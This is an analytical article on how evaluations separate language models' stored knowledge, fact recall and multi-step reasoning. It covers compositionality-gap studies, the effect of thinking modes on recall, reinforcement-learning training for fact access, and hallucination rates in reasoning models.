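A tester can also look for questions on which missing facts are not the main obstacle. OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini have a setting for how much they think before answering. Li and colleagues ran both models on SciReas at the low and high settings and kept every question that either model got wrong at low effort and right at high effort. These 1,260 questions make up SciReas-Pro. They argue that a model has the same facts at both settings because its parameters are the same, so the additional reasoning must have made the difference.

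One question they kept describes a chain of chemical reactions and asks how much carbon is needed to turn the resulting metal oxide back into metal. One they dropped asks which of four molecules has a certain kind of symmetry. A model can mostly answer that by recalling each molecule's structure.

To check the selection, the researchers sampled 80 of the low-effort failures and judged that 90% came from insufficient reasoning rather than missing knowledge. GPT-4.1 judged the whole set and attributed 91% to insufficient reasoning. GPT-5, which was not used to choose the questions, also gained more from high effort on SciReas-Pro (12 points) than on SciReas (3 points).

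However, the human judges were the paper's own authors. Some questions may also have changed from wrong to right because more thinking helped the model recall a fact, and others probably changed by luck. A model that guesses at random twice on a four-option question will be wrong and then right 19% of the time (0.75 × 0.25). On SciEval, one of the ten benchmarks, o3-mini did slightly worse at high effort than at low, so at least as many answers went from right to wrong as from wrong to right. Keeping only questions that changed consistently over several runs would remove most of those that changed by luck.

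The selection also favours calculation. By the researchers' count, 93% of the questions in SciReas-Pro contain numbers that suggest a calculation, compared with 64% of those in SciReas. Of the 88 SciReas-Pro questions without such numbers, the plain Qwen got 11 right, the maths-trained version 12 and the science-trained version 21. Maths training therefore barely helped on questions that need no arithmetic, although 88 questions are too few to be sure.

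## Models that know each fact but fail to combine them

A model can know every fact needed to answer a question and still get the question wrong. To measure how often this happens, a tester asks for each fact separately, then asks the whole question, and counts failures only on questions where the model got every fact right.

Take 100 two-hop questions like the one about the author of *The Hobbit* and his university. Suppose a model can name both the author and that author's university for 70 of them, and answers 49 of those 70 when asked the whole question. The compositionality gap is the share of the 70 that it fails:

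gap = (70 − 49) / 70 = 30%

The gap excludes the other 30 questions because a missing fact could explain a wrong answer to them. In the formula cᵏ × rⁿ, keeping only questions whose facts the model knows sets cᵏ to one, so one minus the gap estimates rⁿ.

Press and colleagues introduced the measure in 2022. According to *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?* (Khandelwal and Pavlick, 2025), Press's team tested OpenAI's GPT-3 models on two-hop questions about celebrities and other encyclopedic facts. The models consistently failed questions whose parts they could answer separately.

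### How luck and memory distort the gap

The model may have reached some of its 49 right answers without combining facts. If its pretraining data included the statement that the author of *The Hobbit* went to Oxford, it can repeat that statement. Suppose it recalled 14 of the 49 answers this way. It then combined facts on 35 of the remaining 56 questions, and the gap is 37.5%. Lucky guesses would also hide about a quarter of failures if each question had four possible answers, so 21 visible failures imply about 28 real ones among all 70 questions, a gap of 40%.

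Lucky guesses on the parts make the gap look too large. Suppose that for 10 of the 70 questions, the model guessed one of the parts correctly and then failed the full question. Those failures come from missing knowledge, and without those questions the gap is 11 out of 60, or 18%.

### The gap in larger models and reasoning models

Khandelwal and Pavlick measured the gap on four tasks with 100 questions each. In two, the model must chain facts, going from a book to its author's birth year or from a national park to the capital of its country. In the other two, it must translate a word's opposite into Spanish, or add 100 to a number and double the result. Each prompt began with ten examples that gave answers without any working.

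| Model | Gap |
|---|---|
| Llama 3, 1 billion parameters | 72% |
| Llama 3, 405 billion | 39% |
| GPT-4o | 49% |
| o4-mini (reasoning model) | 18% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 41% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (reasoning model) | 31% |

Increasing model size narrows the gap by less and less, and the gap didn't shrink at all between the Llama models with 70 and 405 billion parameters. The reasoning models could write up to 2,000 tokens before answering, which probably explains much of their advantage, although o4-mini and GPT-4o may differ in other ways that OpenAI has not disclosed.

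Khandelwal and Pavlick also tested a 3-billion-parameter Llama on 18 tasks, and its gap ranged from 20% to 100%. Across these tasks, how often the model got the parts right did not correlate with how often it got the whole right.

### Checking that a model holds each fact firmly

Asking for each fact several times can reduce the effect of lucky guesses. In *Composition Collapse*, Yu, Xing and colleagues (2026) asked models for the dates of historical events, using four wordings for each. They counted a fact as stable only if the model got it right every time. They included a question only if all its facts were stable and the model also answered each sub-question correctly. The added check removed 15% to 44% of the questions that a single check would have kept, and it lowered the measured failure rate by 2.5 to 9.8 percentage points.

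Yu and colleagues' main test has 390 questions, each needing 2 to 11 facts. The easiest ask which of two events came first, and the events are always more than 50 years apart. Others ask the model to put several events in order, or to pick one that happened after a given event or between two others. Yu and colleagues call the number of facts "depth", but a model can recall the dates in any order and then compare them, so the facts aren't hops in a chain. Models could write one to four sentences before answering.

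Three models of similar size knew about the same share of the facts but did very differently on the two-date questions:

| Model | Training after pretraining | Fact questions right | Two-date questions failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | Rewards for verified answers | 87.7% | 0% of 17 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Rewards based on human preferences | 89.9% | 12% of 25 |
| DeepHermes-3 | Imitation of written reasoning | 88.0% | 47% of 19 |

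With so few questions, the size of these differences is very uncertain. On another set of 360 short questions, DeepHermes-3 failed 16%, Qwen2.5 failed 11% and Qwen3 failed none. On a mixture of science and history questions, each of the three models failed 21% to 27%. Failure rates also rose with the number of dates. Qwen2.5 failed 70% of the questions with four dates and 81% of those with eight.

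The three models also differ in their pretraining, so Yu and colleagues trained copies of Qwen2.5 in different ways on questions with two or four dates. Rewarding right answers cut the failure rate on four-date questions from 70% to 25%. Training on the answers alone cut it to 64%, and training on written solutions raised it to 77%. Accuracy on the separate facts stayed between 85% and 89% throughout. Taken at face value, rewarding right answers improved reasoning without improving knowledge, which satisfies the same half of Sternberg's test as the evidence from model size.

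However, the gain may be overstated, because the models may have trained on the questions they were tested on. The training sets had 120, 210 or 300 questions, depending on how many dates they covered, and the test set had exactly the same numbers of questions for those dates. Gains were much smaller on questions with more dates than the model had trained on. Training on two and four dates cut the failure rate on eight-date questions only from 81% to 74%, whereas training that included eight dates cut it to 36%. Yu and colleagues conclude that the ability to combine facts transfers weakly to longer questions, but memorised answers would produce the same pattern.

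The marking also inflates the failure rates. One answer marked wrong said that Yuri Gagarin's flight came after Sputnik 1 and before the moon landing, which is true, but the expected answer was the Cuban Missile Crisis. Another question asks what happened between the end of the First World War and the invention of the light bulb, though the light bulb was invented decades before the war ended. The expected answer was the French Revolution. One of the researchers re-marked 225 answers without seeing the automatic marks, and the automatic marker had accepted only 56% of those the researcher judged correct. The sample deliberately included many doubtful cases, so the marker probably does better on ordinary answers.

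The fact check has a similar weakness. Llama 3 8B, before any training to follow instructions, got 0% of the fact questions right. A model of that size has almost certainly stored the year the French Revolution began, so it probably failed to answer in the required format. The test only shows that such models couldn't produce the facts in that format, but Yu and colleagues treat them as lacking the knowledge.

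### What a model has to see in training

People outside a company can't check whether its model combined two facts or whether the facts appeared together in its pretraining data, so several teams have trained models on invented facts.

Karmim, Martí and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure*, invented 100,000 people, each with attributes such as a birthday, a university and a closest friend. They pretrained small models on biographies of all of them. For some of the people, they added text that linked one person to another, for example by giving the birthday of someone's friend. They then trained the models further on questions about some of the people in this added text.

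Asked about people who never appeared in linked text, a model correctly answered 97% of single-fact questions but only 1% of two-hop questions. None of the nine formats tried for the linked text raised the two-hop score for these people above 2%. Making the model six times larger didn't help, although the largest had only 774 million parameters.

For people who did appear in linked text, the best format raised the two-hop score to 76%. The models may have done this without combining facts, though. If the training text says when Zinedine's closest friend was born, a model can store that date as one more fact about Zinedine. Formats that always named the friend scored about 2%, while those that left the friend unnamed scored 54% or more, which fits this explanation. Karmim and colleagues also suspect that the models learned associations for particular people rather than a general way of combining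 facts.

Larger models have the same problem with facts they learn during fine-tuning, which is further training of a finished model on a small set of examples. Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024), in *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, fine-tuned four models, including GPT-4o, on invented facts, such as that Russ is married to Hay and that Hay was born in a city called Showing. The models recalled the separate facts perfectly and could usually work out where Russ's spouse was born if they wrote out the steps. When they had to answer directly, they did no better than chance, although the training data included direct answers to the same kind of question about 450 other couples.

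The result depended on how the model had encountered the facts. Llama 3 8B scored above chance when both facts were in the same training document or in the prompt. It also succeeded when one fact was invented and the other was real. For example, Balesni and colleagues taught it that a fictional person's favourite programming language was Scala, then asked who created that person's favourite language. It answered about 20% of such questions directly. It knew the real fact about 65% of the time, which suggests that it combined the facts in roughly 30% of the cases where it knew both, a gap of about 70%.

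Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) offer an explanation for this failure in *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*. They trained a small model on abstract facts split into two groups. The model saw every fact on its own, but its two-hop training questions used facts from only one group.

 In the test, the model could use an unpractised fact as the first hop but never as the second.

Their explanation is that the two lookups happen in different layers. Text passes through the model's layers once, from bottom to top. On a single-fact question, the lower layers find the answer and the upper layers only pass it on. On a two-hop question, the upper layers have to do the second lookup, which they have never done for unpractised facts. When Zhang and colleagues sent the text through the same layers twice, so that both lookups used the same parameters, the model succeeded on every kind of two-hop question.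 This may also explain the Scala result, where the real fact always came second and had probably been used that way in pretraining text.

Models can also learn longer chains, but the number of training questions they need grows very quickly. In *Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning*, Yao, Du and colleagues (2025) trained small models on 500 invented people linked by 20 relations, such as "teacher" and "instructor". The table shows how many training questions the model needed to answer over 80% of new ones directly.

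| Hops | Possible chains from each person | Training questions |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 400 | 20,000 |
| 3 | 8,000 | 200,000 |
| 4 | 160,000 | 2,000,000 |

Questions with more hops require more training questions because the number of possible chains grows twentyfold with each hop. When Yao and colleagues allowed only one relation at each of the first two hops, 20,000 training questions were enough for four hops. Teaching shorter chains first also reduced the number needed, but that number still grew with each added hop. A model that writes out its steps avoids most of this increase, because each step is then a single lookup.

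### Answering at once

Commercial models learn from far more text than these small ones, and their ability to combine facts without writing out the steps varies widely with the kind of fact. In *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, Yang, Kassner and colleagues (2025) left out questions whose starting point and answer might have appeared together in training text. The best models combined the facts 80% of the time when the link between them was a country, but only 5% of the time when it was a year. An example of the harder kind is "Which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born?"

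The ability also seems to appear late in pretraining. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) reports a test in which models had to give a person's birth year by way of another person. All the models scored at least 99% on the one-hop version. On the two-hop version, only Transformers (the standard design for language models) with 8 billion parameters, trained on a trillion tokens, reached about 50%. Most of the others scored close to chance, and even the largest lost most of their advantage when the prompt included 500 tokens of background text.

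Newer commercial models do much better. One kind of question asks which element has an atomic number equal to the age at which Nikola Tesla died. (He died at 86, and element 86 is radon.) These are the scores of three models on a set of such questions when they had to answer immediately:

| Model | Two hops | Three hops |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 10% | 4% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 31% | 7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 60% | 34% |

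The prompts for Opus 4 and Gemini 3 Pro also contained the numbers from 1 to 300 after the question. These carry no information about the answer but let the model do more computation before it replies. Without them, Gemini 3 Pro scored 46% on two-hop questions and 18% on three-hop questions. Google doesn't let users turn off Gemini's reasoning, so there is a small chance that it used hidden reasoning. No model did much better than chance on four-hop questions.

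OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra has since done better. One question asks for the element whose atomic number is the number of letters in the surname of the inventor Belgrade's airport is named after. Astra answered correctly in all 20 attempts, and the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol in 30%. When the question described Belgrade as the capital farthest down the Danube, Astra's score fell to 70% and Sol's to zero. When the river also had to be worked out from Einstein's birthplace, Astra scored 20%. These are only a few handwritten questions, but they suggest that Astra can often combine four or five facts without writing out the intermediate steps.

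Press reports have said that Astra reuses its layers, much as Zhang and colleagues' model did. Sebastian Raschka, who writes about how language models work, cautions that the reports may have misunderstood the method. He also points out that making a model larger adds computation before each token too, so Astra's results don't show that reusing layers is the cause.

### Telling storage, access and combination apart

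Claude Opus 4.5 had the facts and could combine them, but it usually had to write out the steps to do so. On the questions about elements and similar facts, it got 99.7% of the single hops right and 97% of the whole questions when it could reason first. When it had to answer immediately, it did worse than Opus 4.

Yu and colleagues found the same on a smaller scale when they turned on Qwen3's longer reasoning. Without it, the model's failure rate rose from 57% to 92% as the questions went from four dates to eight, but with it the rate stayed between 19% and 29%. Of the 32 failures they rechecked, 23 became correct. The model still failed 53% of the questions about which event came after another. Some of those questions may be faulty, since the example printed for that type has two correct answers.

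A wrong answer to a multi-hop question can therefore have at least four causes, which different tests can distinguish:

| What the model does | Likely problem |
|---|---|
| Misses the fact however the tester asks, even with options to choose from | The fact isn't stored |
| Gives the fact in some wordings and not others | Access to the fact is unreliable |
| Gives every fact reliably, and answers the whole only with written reasoning | It can't combine the facts without writing |
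| Gives every fact reliably, and fails even with written reasoning | It makes errors in the reasoning itself |

The compositionality gap alone can't separate the last two rows. It also can't identify failures to recall a fact that occur only inside a longer question, as when a model can state New York's offset if asked but doesn't recall it while working out the time there. Supplying the facts in the question helps isolate these failures. Suppose the model with the 30% gap fails only 10% of the same 70 questions when given the facts. About 20 of the 30 points then come from failures to recall the facts when needed, and about 10 from errors in using them.

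Yu and colleagues tried something similar with Qwen2.5, using facts about fictional families, places and numbers. The model still failed most of the questions whose parts it could answer, and they conclude that the problem is combining facts, not looking them up. But even with the facts in the prompt, it answered all the parts correctly for only 36 of 165 questions. It had so much trouble reading facts from its prompt that the results are weak evidence about how well it would combine them.

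## Switching reasoning on, and training for it

On the multi-hop questions in the last section, models did much better when they could write out their steps first. Many models have a setting that turns this thinking on or off without changing their parameters. But thinking also helps models remember facts, so we can't simply treat what a model gets right without thinking as its knowledge and what it gains by thinking as its reasoning.

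### The gain from thinking

Yang, Gao and Wu (2025), in *Decoupling Knowledge and Reasoning in LLMs*, applied this idea to 15 models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. Each model answered the multiple-choice questions in MMLU twice. In fast mode, it could reply only with a single letter. In slow mode, it had to explore the question at length, check its steps and revise them before answering. They define

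knowledge = fast accuracy

reasoning gain = slow accuracy − fast accuracy

Thinking can also turn a right answer into a wrong one, so the gain from slow mode has two parts. The correction rate is the share of wrong fast answers that become right in slow mode, and the overthinking rate is the share of right fast answers that become wrong.

reasoning gain = correction rate × (1 − fast accuracy) − overthinking rate × fast accuracy

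QwQ-32B, a reasoning model, got 77.7% right in fast mode. Thinking corrected 54.6% of the other 22.3%, which added 12.2 points, and spoiled 5.5% of the right answers, which cost 4.3. The gain is therefore 7.9 points. (The paper's table gives 10.0 points for both parts, apparently by mistake, since they would cancel out.)

| Model | Fast | Slow | Gain | Correction rate | Overthinking rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
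| Llama, 1 billion parameters | 35.1% | 35.1% | 0.1 | 29.4% | 52.6% |
| Llama, 8 billion | 60.3% | 65.7% | 5.4 | 40.0% | 17.3% |
| Llama, 70 billion | 81.1% | 82.4% | 1.3 | 38.1% | 7.2% |
| Qwen, 32 billion | 79.5% | 81.1% | 1.5 | 33.9% | 6.8% |
| QwQ-32B | 77.7% | 85.6% | 7.9 | 54.6% | 5.5% |

Between the smallest and largest Llama, accuracy in fast mode rose by 46 points, while the gain from reasoning rose by about one point. Yang, Gao and Wu conclude that size improves knowledge more than reasoning. This agrees with the evidence on model size, but their measure exaggerates the difference. The largest Llama got only 18.9% of the questions wrong in fast mode, so it could not have gained more than 18.9 points from reasoning.

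The correction and overthinking rates are more informative because they don't depend on how much room is left for improvement. As models get larger, most of the improvement is in the overthinking rate. A model that picked its second answer at random from the four options would correct 25% of its mistakes and change 75% of its right answers to wrong ones, so the smallest Llama's correction rate of 29% is barely better than chance.

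The average gain from thinking across the 15 models was 19.0 points in mathematics, 11.5 in physics and 8.6 in chemistry, but −0.9 in law, −1.4 in history and −3.0 in political science. Yang, Gao and Wu explain that mistakes in fact-heavy subjects come from missing knowledge, which thinking can't supply. If this were the whole explanation, the gain from thinking would be a fairly clean measure of reasoning.

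### Thinking on questions that need no reasoning

*Thinking to Recall* tests whether thinking helps on questions that need almost no reasoning. It compares Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen3-32B with thinking on and off. It uses 1,000 questions from SimpleQA Verified, a corrected version of SimpleQA, and 1,000 from EntityQuestions, whose questions follow fixed one-hop templates.

Thinking raised accuracy on both sets. The researchers then sampled up to 100 answers to each question and counted the question as solved if any answer was right. The advantage persisted and often grew, and in some cases the share of questions solved nearly doubled. Thinking therefore lets a model give answers that it would almost never give otherwise.

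SimpleQA Verified labels the questions that need several steps or some reasoning. If thinking helped mainly by improving reasoning, these questions should benefit most, but the researchers found no sign that they did. This evidence is weak, because about 90% of the questions are single-hop and the estimates for the rest are imprecise.

To find out why thinking helps, the researchers replaced Gemini 2.5 Flash's reasoning with the sentence "Let me think." repeated to the same length. These are the model's scores:

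| Text before the answer | SimpleQA Verified | EntityQuestions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20.6% | 45.7% |
| "Let me think." repeated | 26.2% | 55.4% |
| The model's own reasoning | 27.9% | 56.9% |

The last row comes from a separate calculation, so the comparison is approximate. On a single attempt, meaningless filler seems to produce over three-quarters of the gain, probably because each extra token gives the model more computation before it answers, as the numbers from 1 to 300 did for Gemini 3 Pro. Writing the sentence only once helped less, so the gain doesn't come just from switching to thinking mode. On SimpleQA Verified, filler helped more as it grew to about 2,000 tokens, and less beyond that.

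Filler never fully matched real reasoning, and the remaining difference was larger when the model had many attempts. Most of that difference seems to come from recalling related facts. The researchers extracted the facts from the model's reasoning, deleted any statement that gave away the answer, and gave the rest to the model with thinking off. This recovered most of the gain across repeated attempts, far more than filler of similar length did.

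When asked for the tenth king of Nepal, Gemini 2.5 Flash gave the wrong name with thinking off. With thinking on, it listed the kings in order and correctly answered Birendra. It also got the answer right with thinking off when the researchers gave it the list with the tenth king left out. The paper treats this as recall, although listing kings and counting to ten is also a simple procedure. Thinking can help a model reach a stored fact by reasoning, so a single-fact question doesn't always isolate recall.

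### When the recalled facts are false

The facts a model recalls while thinking can also be wrong. The researchers had Gemini 2.5 Flash check each fact using web search. On SimpleQA Verified, 41.4% of the chains of thought with only true facts led to a correct answer, compared with 26.4% of those with at least one false fact. On EntityQuestions, the figures were 71.1% and 32.2%.

Hard questions lead to both false facts and wrong answers, which explains some of this difference. The researchers therefore compared chains of thought for the same question. They plotted the accuracy of chains with false facts against that of chains without them, and fitted a line with a slope of 0.84 on SimpleQA Verified and 0.86 on EntityQuestions. A slope of 1 would mean no difference, so they conclude that false facts make wrong answers more likely.

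The slope is weak evidence that false facts do harm, because it could fall below 1 even if they did none. Each question's accuracy can be estimated from as few as ten chains of thought, so the values on the horizontal axis are noisy, and noise there flattens a fitted line. Even a real difference wouldn't prove that the false fact caused the wrong answer, because both could come from the model's weak grasp of the topic.

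Still, checking the facts in a chain of thought is useful in practice. Keeping only chains that state facts, all of them true, would raise expected accuracy on SimpleQA Verified from 27.9% to 31.3%.

### Stored facts and accessible facts

If thinking helps recall, it should help mostly with facts the model has stored. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tested this on 13 models with 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. They counted a fact as stored if the model, without thinking, could either complete the original passage with it or answer a question placed after the passage. They counted it as known only if the model could answer four questions about it without the passage. Two of the four questions reversed the fact, for example by asking which band played its first gig at the Boardwalk club instead of where Oasis played theirs.

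GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro stored 95% to 98% of the facts, but failed to recall 26% to 34% of them without thinking and 11% to 12% with it. Models with reasoning training recovered 40% to 65% of the facts they had stored but couldn't state directly, and at most 20% of the facts they hadn't stored. This is good evidence that thinking mainly helps models recall facts they have already stored.

However, the test for storage may count facts that the model never stored, so some apparent failures of recall could be missing facts. The passages average 116 words, and a strong model may guess some facts from that context, even though the researchers removed those that seemed easy to guess. The facts are also fairly prominent, since they appear in Wikipedia. On Li's test of obscure facts, thinking barely helped, as we'd expect if the models had never stored those facts.

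Knowledge coverage therefore has two parts. If a model has stored a share s of a domain's facts and can recall a stored fact with probability a, then c = s × a, and the formula for a closed-book score becomes

accuracy = (s × a)ᵏ × rⁿ

Thinking leaves s alone but can raise both a and r. Suppose a model has stored 97% of the facts and can state 70% without thinking and 86% with it, roughly like the strongest models in this study. Suppose thinking also raises its accuracy per step from 0.90 to 0.95. These are its scores on questions with two facts and four steps, like the Tokyo one:

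| | Without thinking | With thinking | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closed-book | 32.1% | 60.2% | 28.1 |
| Facts supplied | 65.6% | 81.5% | 15.8 |

The method of Yang, Gao and Wu gives this model a reasoning gain of 28.1 points. But better recall alone would multiply its closed-book score by 1.51, and better reasoning alone by 1.24, so recall accounts for more of the gain than reasoning does. When the model is given the facts, the gain comes only from reasoning.

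### What this means for measures based on thinking

Fast accuracy isn't a clean measure of knowledge either, because it includes reasoning that a model does without writing anything down. GPT-6 Astra can often combine four or five facts this way. If a new model does more of its reasoning silently, its measured knowledge will rise and its measured reasoning gain will shrink, even if it knows no more than before.

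Thinking helped recall in two studies but lowered scores in history and political science. One possible reason for the difference is that MMLU is multiple-choice. Calderon and colleagues found that models were worse at answering reverse questions than direct ones, but no worse at picking the answer from a list. A model that only has to recognise an answer has less trouble with recall, so thinking can help less.

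Another reason is that most of the 15 models had no reasoning training and were thinking at length only because they were prompted to. QwQ-32B gained 10.5 points in law and 4.1 in history, while Qwen, with the same number of parameters, lost 2.3 and 2.0. QwQ still lost 1.5 points in political science. The large gain in mathematics probably does come mostly from reasoning, because mathematics questions need many steps and few obscure facts.

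The same objection applies to SciReas-Pro, a set of science questions that a model got right only with more thinking. The extra thinking may have helped the model recall facts as well as reason with them. Li and colleagues also tried selecting questions by turning Qwen3-32B's thinking on and off. In *Thinking to Recall*, turning thinking on nearly doubled the share of SimpleQA Verified questions that Qwen3-32B could solve over repeated attempts.

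Their human check doesn't fully answer the objection, because a model that stopped before it recalled the right fact could look much the same as one that stopped before it finished reasoning. The effect on SciReas-Pro is probably modest, because most of its questions seem to need a calculation. It would be much larger in subjects such as medicine or law. Supplying the facts at both effort levels would remove most of the problem.

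### Training models to recall

Thinking helps a model access the facts it knows only while it works on the current answer, but training might improve that access permanently. Two studies from 2026 tried this with reinforcement learning, in which a model answers many questions and training makes the rewarded answers more likely.

Ma and Hewitt (2026), in *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models*, first tested whether reasoning models already think as well as they can when recalling facts, by adding "think step-by-step" to the prompts for four models. This raised scores by an average of 0.8 points on TriviaQA and Natural Questions, but lowered three of the four models' scores on competition mathematics. Ma and Hewitt suggest that the models' earlier training taught them to reason well about mathematics but less well about their own knowledge.

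They then trained gpt-oss-20b, an OpenAI model with 20 billion parameters, on TriviaQA questions. The model wrote out its reasoning, but the reward depended almost entirely on its final answer, with a small penalty for using the wrong format. An exact match earned a full point, and an answer that contained the right phrase earned half a point.

In *Beyond Reasoning*, Yang, Zang and colleagues (2026) trained models to answer at once, without any reasoning. The models received a reward of one for a correct answer and zero otherwise, with another language model judging the answers. The researchers removed any test question that asked about the same fact as a training question, so the models couldn't have memorised the test answers during this training.

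The table shows scores before and after training. Ma and Hewitt trained only on TriviaQA, while Yang, Zang and colleagues trained a separate model for each test.

| Test | gpt-oss-20b, with reasoning | Llama 3.1 8B, answering at once |
|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 60.1% → 70.0% | 63.5% → 69.9% |
| Natural Questions | 30.7% → 34.9% | 30.2% → 46.4% |
| PopQA (includes many little-known subjects) | not tested | 23.5% → 31.4% |
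| HotpotQA (multi-hop questions) | 25.5% → 27.6% | not tested |
| SimpleQA | 3.5% → 4.1% | 5.4% → 4.7% |

The gains for Llama are typical of the three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters in *Beyond Reasoning*. A Qwen model with 72 billion parameters gained about as much on Natural Questions, rising from 34.6% to 49.6%. On SimpleQA, Ma and Hewitt's model improved significantly only when an answer had to match the expected one exactly (from 1.8% to 3.3%), not under the more lenient marking used in the table. None of the three models in *Beyond Reasoning* improved meaningfully on SimpleQA. Yang, Zang and colleagues attribute this to a lack of rewards, since training has little to reinforce when a model almost never answers correctly.

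They also compared this training with methods that need less compute. Taking the most common of 32 answers helped only a little, which fits Arbuzov and colleagues' argument that voting corrects random errors but not gaps in knowledge. Chain of thought helped more, but inconsistently, and reinforcement learning beat both.

### Whether training adds facts

The reward depends only on whether the model's answer was right, so this training provides no new text to learn from. It could still teach a new fact if the model happened to guess the right answer and the reward reinforced it. But this can't explain better scores on facts that never came up in training.

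Yang, Zang and colleagues looked for further evidence that the model already had the facts it gained. Before training, they sampled 128 answers to each test question. They then took the questions that the model initially got wrong and checked how many it got right after training:

| Correct answers out of 128 before training | Questions right after training |
|---|---|
| 0 | 6% to 13% |
| 9 to 16 | About 52% |
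| 65 or more | About 84% |

The training mostly helped with answers that the model already gave occasionally. On Natural Questions, the trained models did as well with one or two attempts as the untrained ones did with 16 or 32. With 256 attempts, the difference narrowed substantially, so the untrained models could already produce most of the answers.

That doesn't prove the model had stored every one of them. If a question asks for a country or a year, 256 attempts can produce the right answer by luck. The model may also have learned what kind of answer a test requires, such as a full name or a year instead of an exact date. This could help explain the large gain on Natural Questions, which consists of real search queries. Training on one test did improve scores on others, except where SimpleQA was involved, so the gain doesn't come only from learning one test's conventions.

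The exact-match score of gpt-oss-20b on TriviaQA rose by 27 points, from 36.5% to 63.6%, but its score under more lenient marking rose by only 10 points. Much of the exact-match gain must come from learning to give a short answer in the expected form, so the lenient scores in the table measure recall better.

The training didn't visibly improve the model's reasoning about facts. Ma and Hewitt report that the average chain of thought grew from 94 to 107 tokens. On questions that only the trained model answered correctly, it often just stated the right answer earlier. They also found that the model improved on competition mathematics, which hints that training for recall can affect reasoning too.

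### More answers, right and wrong

Early evidence went against the idea that reasoning models make fewer false claims, which we might expect if reasoning training improves access to facts. In April 2025, OpenAI's system card for o3 and o4-mini, a report on the models' tests and risks, compared these two reasoning models with an earlier one, o1. The tests included PersonQA, which asks for publicly available facts about people, and SimpleQA, which covers a wider range of topics.

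| | o1 | o3 | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| PersonQA: right | 47% | 59% | 36% |
| PersonQA: wrong | 16% | 33% | 48% |
| SimpleQA: right | 47% | 49% | 20% |
| SimpleQA: wrong | 44% | 51% | 79% |

The two rates never add up to more than 100%, so they appear to be shares of all the questions. This differs from the hallucination rate in AA-Omniscience, which is a share of the questions a model doesn't get right.

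On PersonQA, o3 gave twice as many wrong answers as o1, but also more right ones. OpenAI explains that o3 makes more claims overall, and the figures support this. If the remaining questions are ones the model didn't answer, o1 answered 63% of the questions and o3 answered 92%. Of the additional 29 points, 12 were right and 17 were wrong. That is an accuracy of 41%, much lower than o1's 75% on the questions it chose to answer, as we'd expect if o1 had been declining the harder ones. So o3 was more willing to guess, and it probably didn't know less than o1.

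OpenAI attributes o4-mini's poor results to its smaller size. It says it doesn't know why o3 and o1 differ and that more research is needed. o1 also had reasoning training, so the comparison can't show what such training does in general.

Comparing the same model before and after training is more informative. Li and Ng (2025), in *The Hallucination Dilemma*, report that reinforcement learning for reasoning significantly increased false claims in Qwen2.5 and Llama models. Part of their explanation is that the training can settle on poor strategies. Ren, Qiao and colleagues (2025), in *KnowRL*, found that rewarding only the final answer improves reasoning but doesn't ensure that the thinking is based on facts.

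Rewards can have this effect because of how they score wrong answers. If a right answer earns one point and everything else earns zero, a guess with a 10% chance of being right earns 0.1 points on average and "I don't know" earns nothing, so the model should always guess. If a wrong answer instead loses one point, the same guess loses 0.8 points on average, and the model should answer only when it is more than 50% sure. The two recall studies used the first kind of reward, so their models may also have become more willing to guess.

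Both teams that found the problem reduced it by rewarding true statements in the model's reasoning. Li and Ng's method checks each reasoning step against evidence and adjusts the training accordingly. It also improved reasoning accuracy. This suggests that false claims result from what developers reward, and that reasoning training doesn't have to increase them.

### Newer models

A January 2026 survey, *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models*, finds growing evidence that reasoning models make more false claims. It notes that researchers disagree about whether this holds for models that have undergone full post-training, as commercial models have.

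OpenAI's later models suggest that developers can reduce the problem. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5 reports significant progress in reducing false claims and presents GPT-5's thinking models as the successors to o3 and o4-mini. Wizwand's *Fact-seeking Question Answering on SimpleQA no web*, a leaderboard that collects scores from elsewhere, gives these figures for SimpleQA without browsing:

| Model | Right | Wrong |
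|---|---|---|
| o3 | 54% | 46% |
| GPT-5 thinking | 55% | 40% |
| o4-mini | 24% | 75% |
| GPT-5 thinking mini | 22% | 26% |

These figures are second-hand, and those for o3 and o4-mini differ by a few points from the ones in OpenAI's system card. But GPT-5 thinking mini gave almost as many right answers as o4-mini and about a third as many wrong ones, a change too large for those discrepancies to matter. Both are reasoning models, so the difference probably comes from how OpenAI trained them to handle uncertainty.

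The results for Anthropic's 2026 models are mixed. The Claude Sonnet 5 system card reports that the model makes markedly fewer false claims than Sonnet 4.6. The July system card for Claude Opus 5 describes a surprising number of cases in which the model confidently gave an answer it was unsure of. The Claude Mythos 5.1 system card reports that the model declines fewer closed-book questions than Mythos 5 and gives more right answers and more wrong ones, with a slightly lower net score. This is the same pattern as o1 and o3, on a smaller scale. Anthropic doesn't attribute these changes to reasoning training, and such models differ from their predecessors in many other ways.

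### Which ability reasoning training changes

Reasoning training changes at least three things: how reliably a model gets each step right, how easily it recalls stored facts, and how readily it answers when unsure.

The evidence for better reasoning steps is strongest where the facts are easy to recall or supplied to the model. When Yu and colleagues rewarded a model for right answers, it got better at combining dates but no better at recalling them. In KRUX, reasoning-trained models usually still did better than plain models given the same facts. Both experiments had flaws, but their results agree.

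In KRUX, training on mathematics also seems to have improved access to stored scientific facts. None of these experiments shows reasoning training adding many facts to what a model has stored. Larger models store more. Calderon and colleagues found that as Google's Gemma 3 grew from 1 to 27 billion parameters, the share of facts it hadn't stored and couldn't work out fell from 85% to 23%. But the share it had stored and couldn't recall even with thinking rose as high as 33%.

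This also explains how recall can improve with reasoning training while Li's scores on obscure facts barely rose over time at a fixed model size. Better access can't help with a fact the model never stored. Because reasoning training can raise both access and step accuracy, storage seems more causally separate from reasoning than knowledge coverage does.

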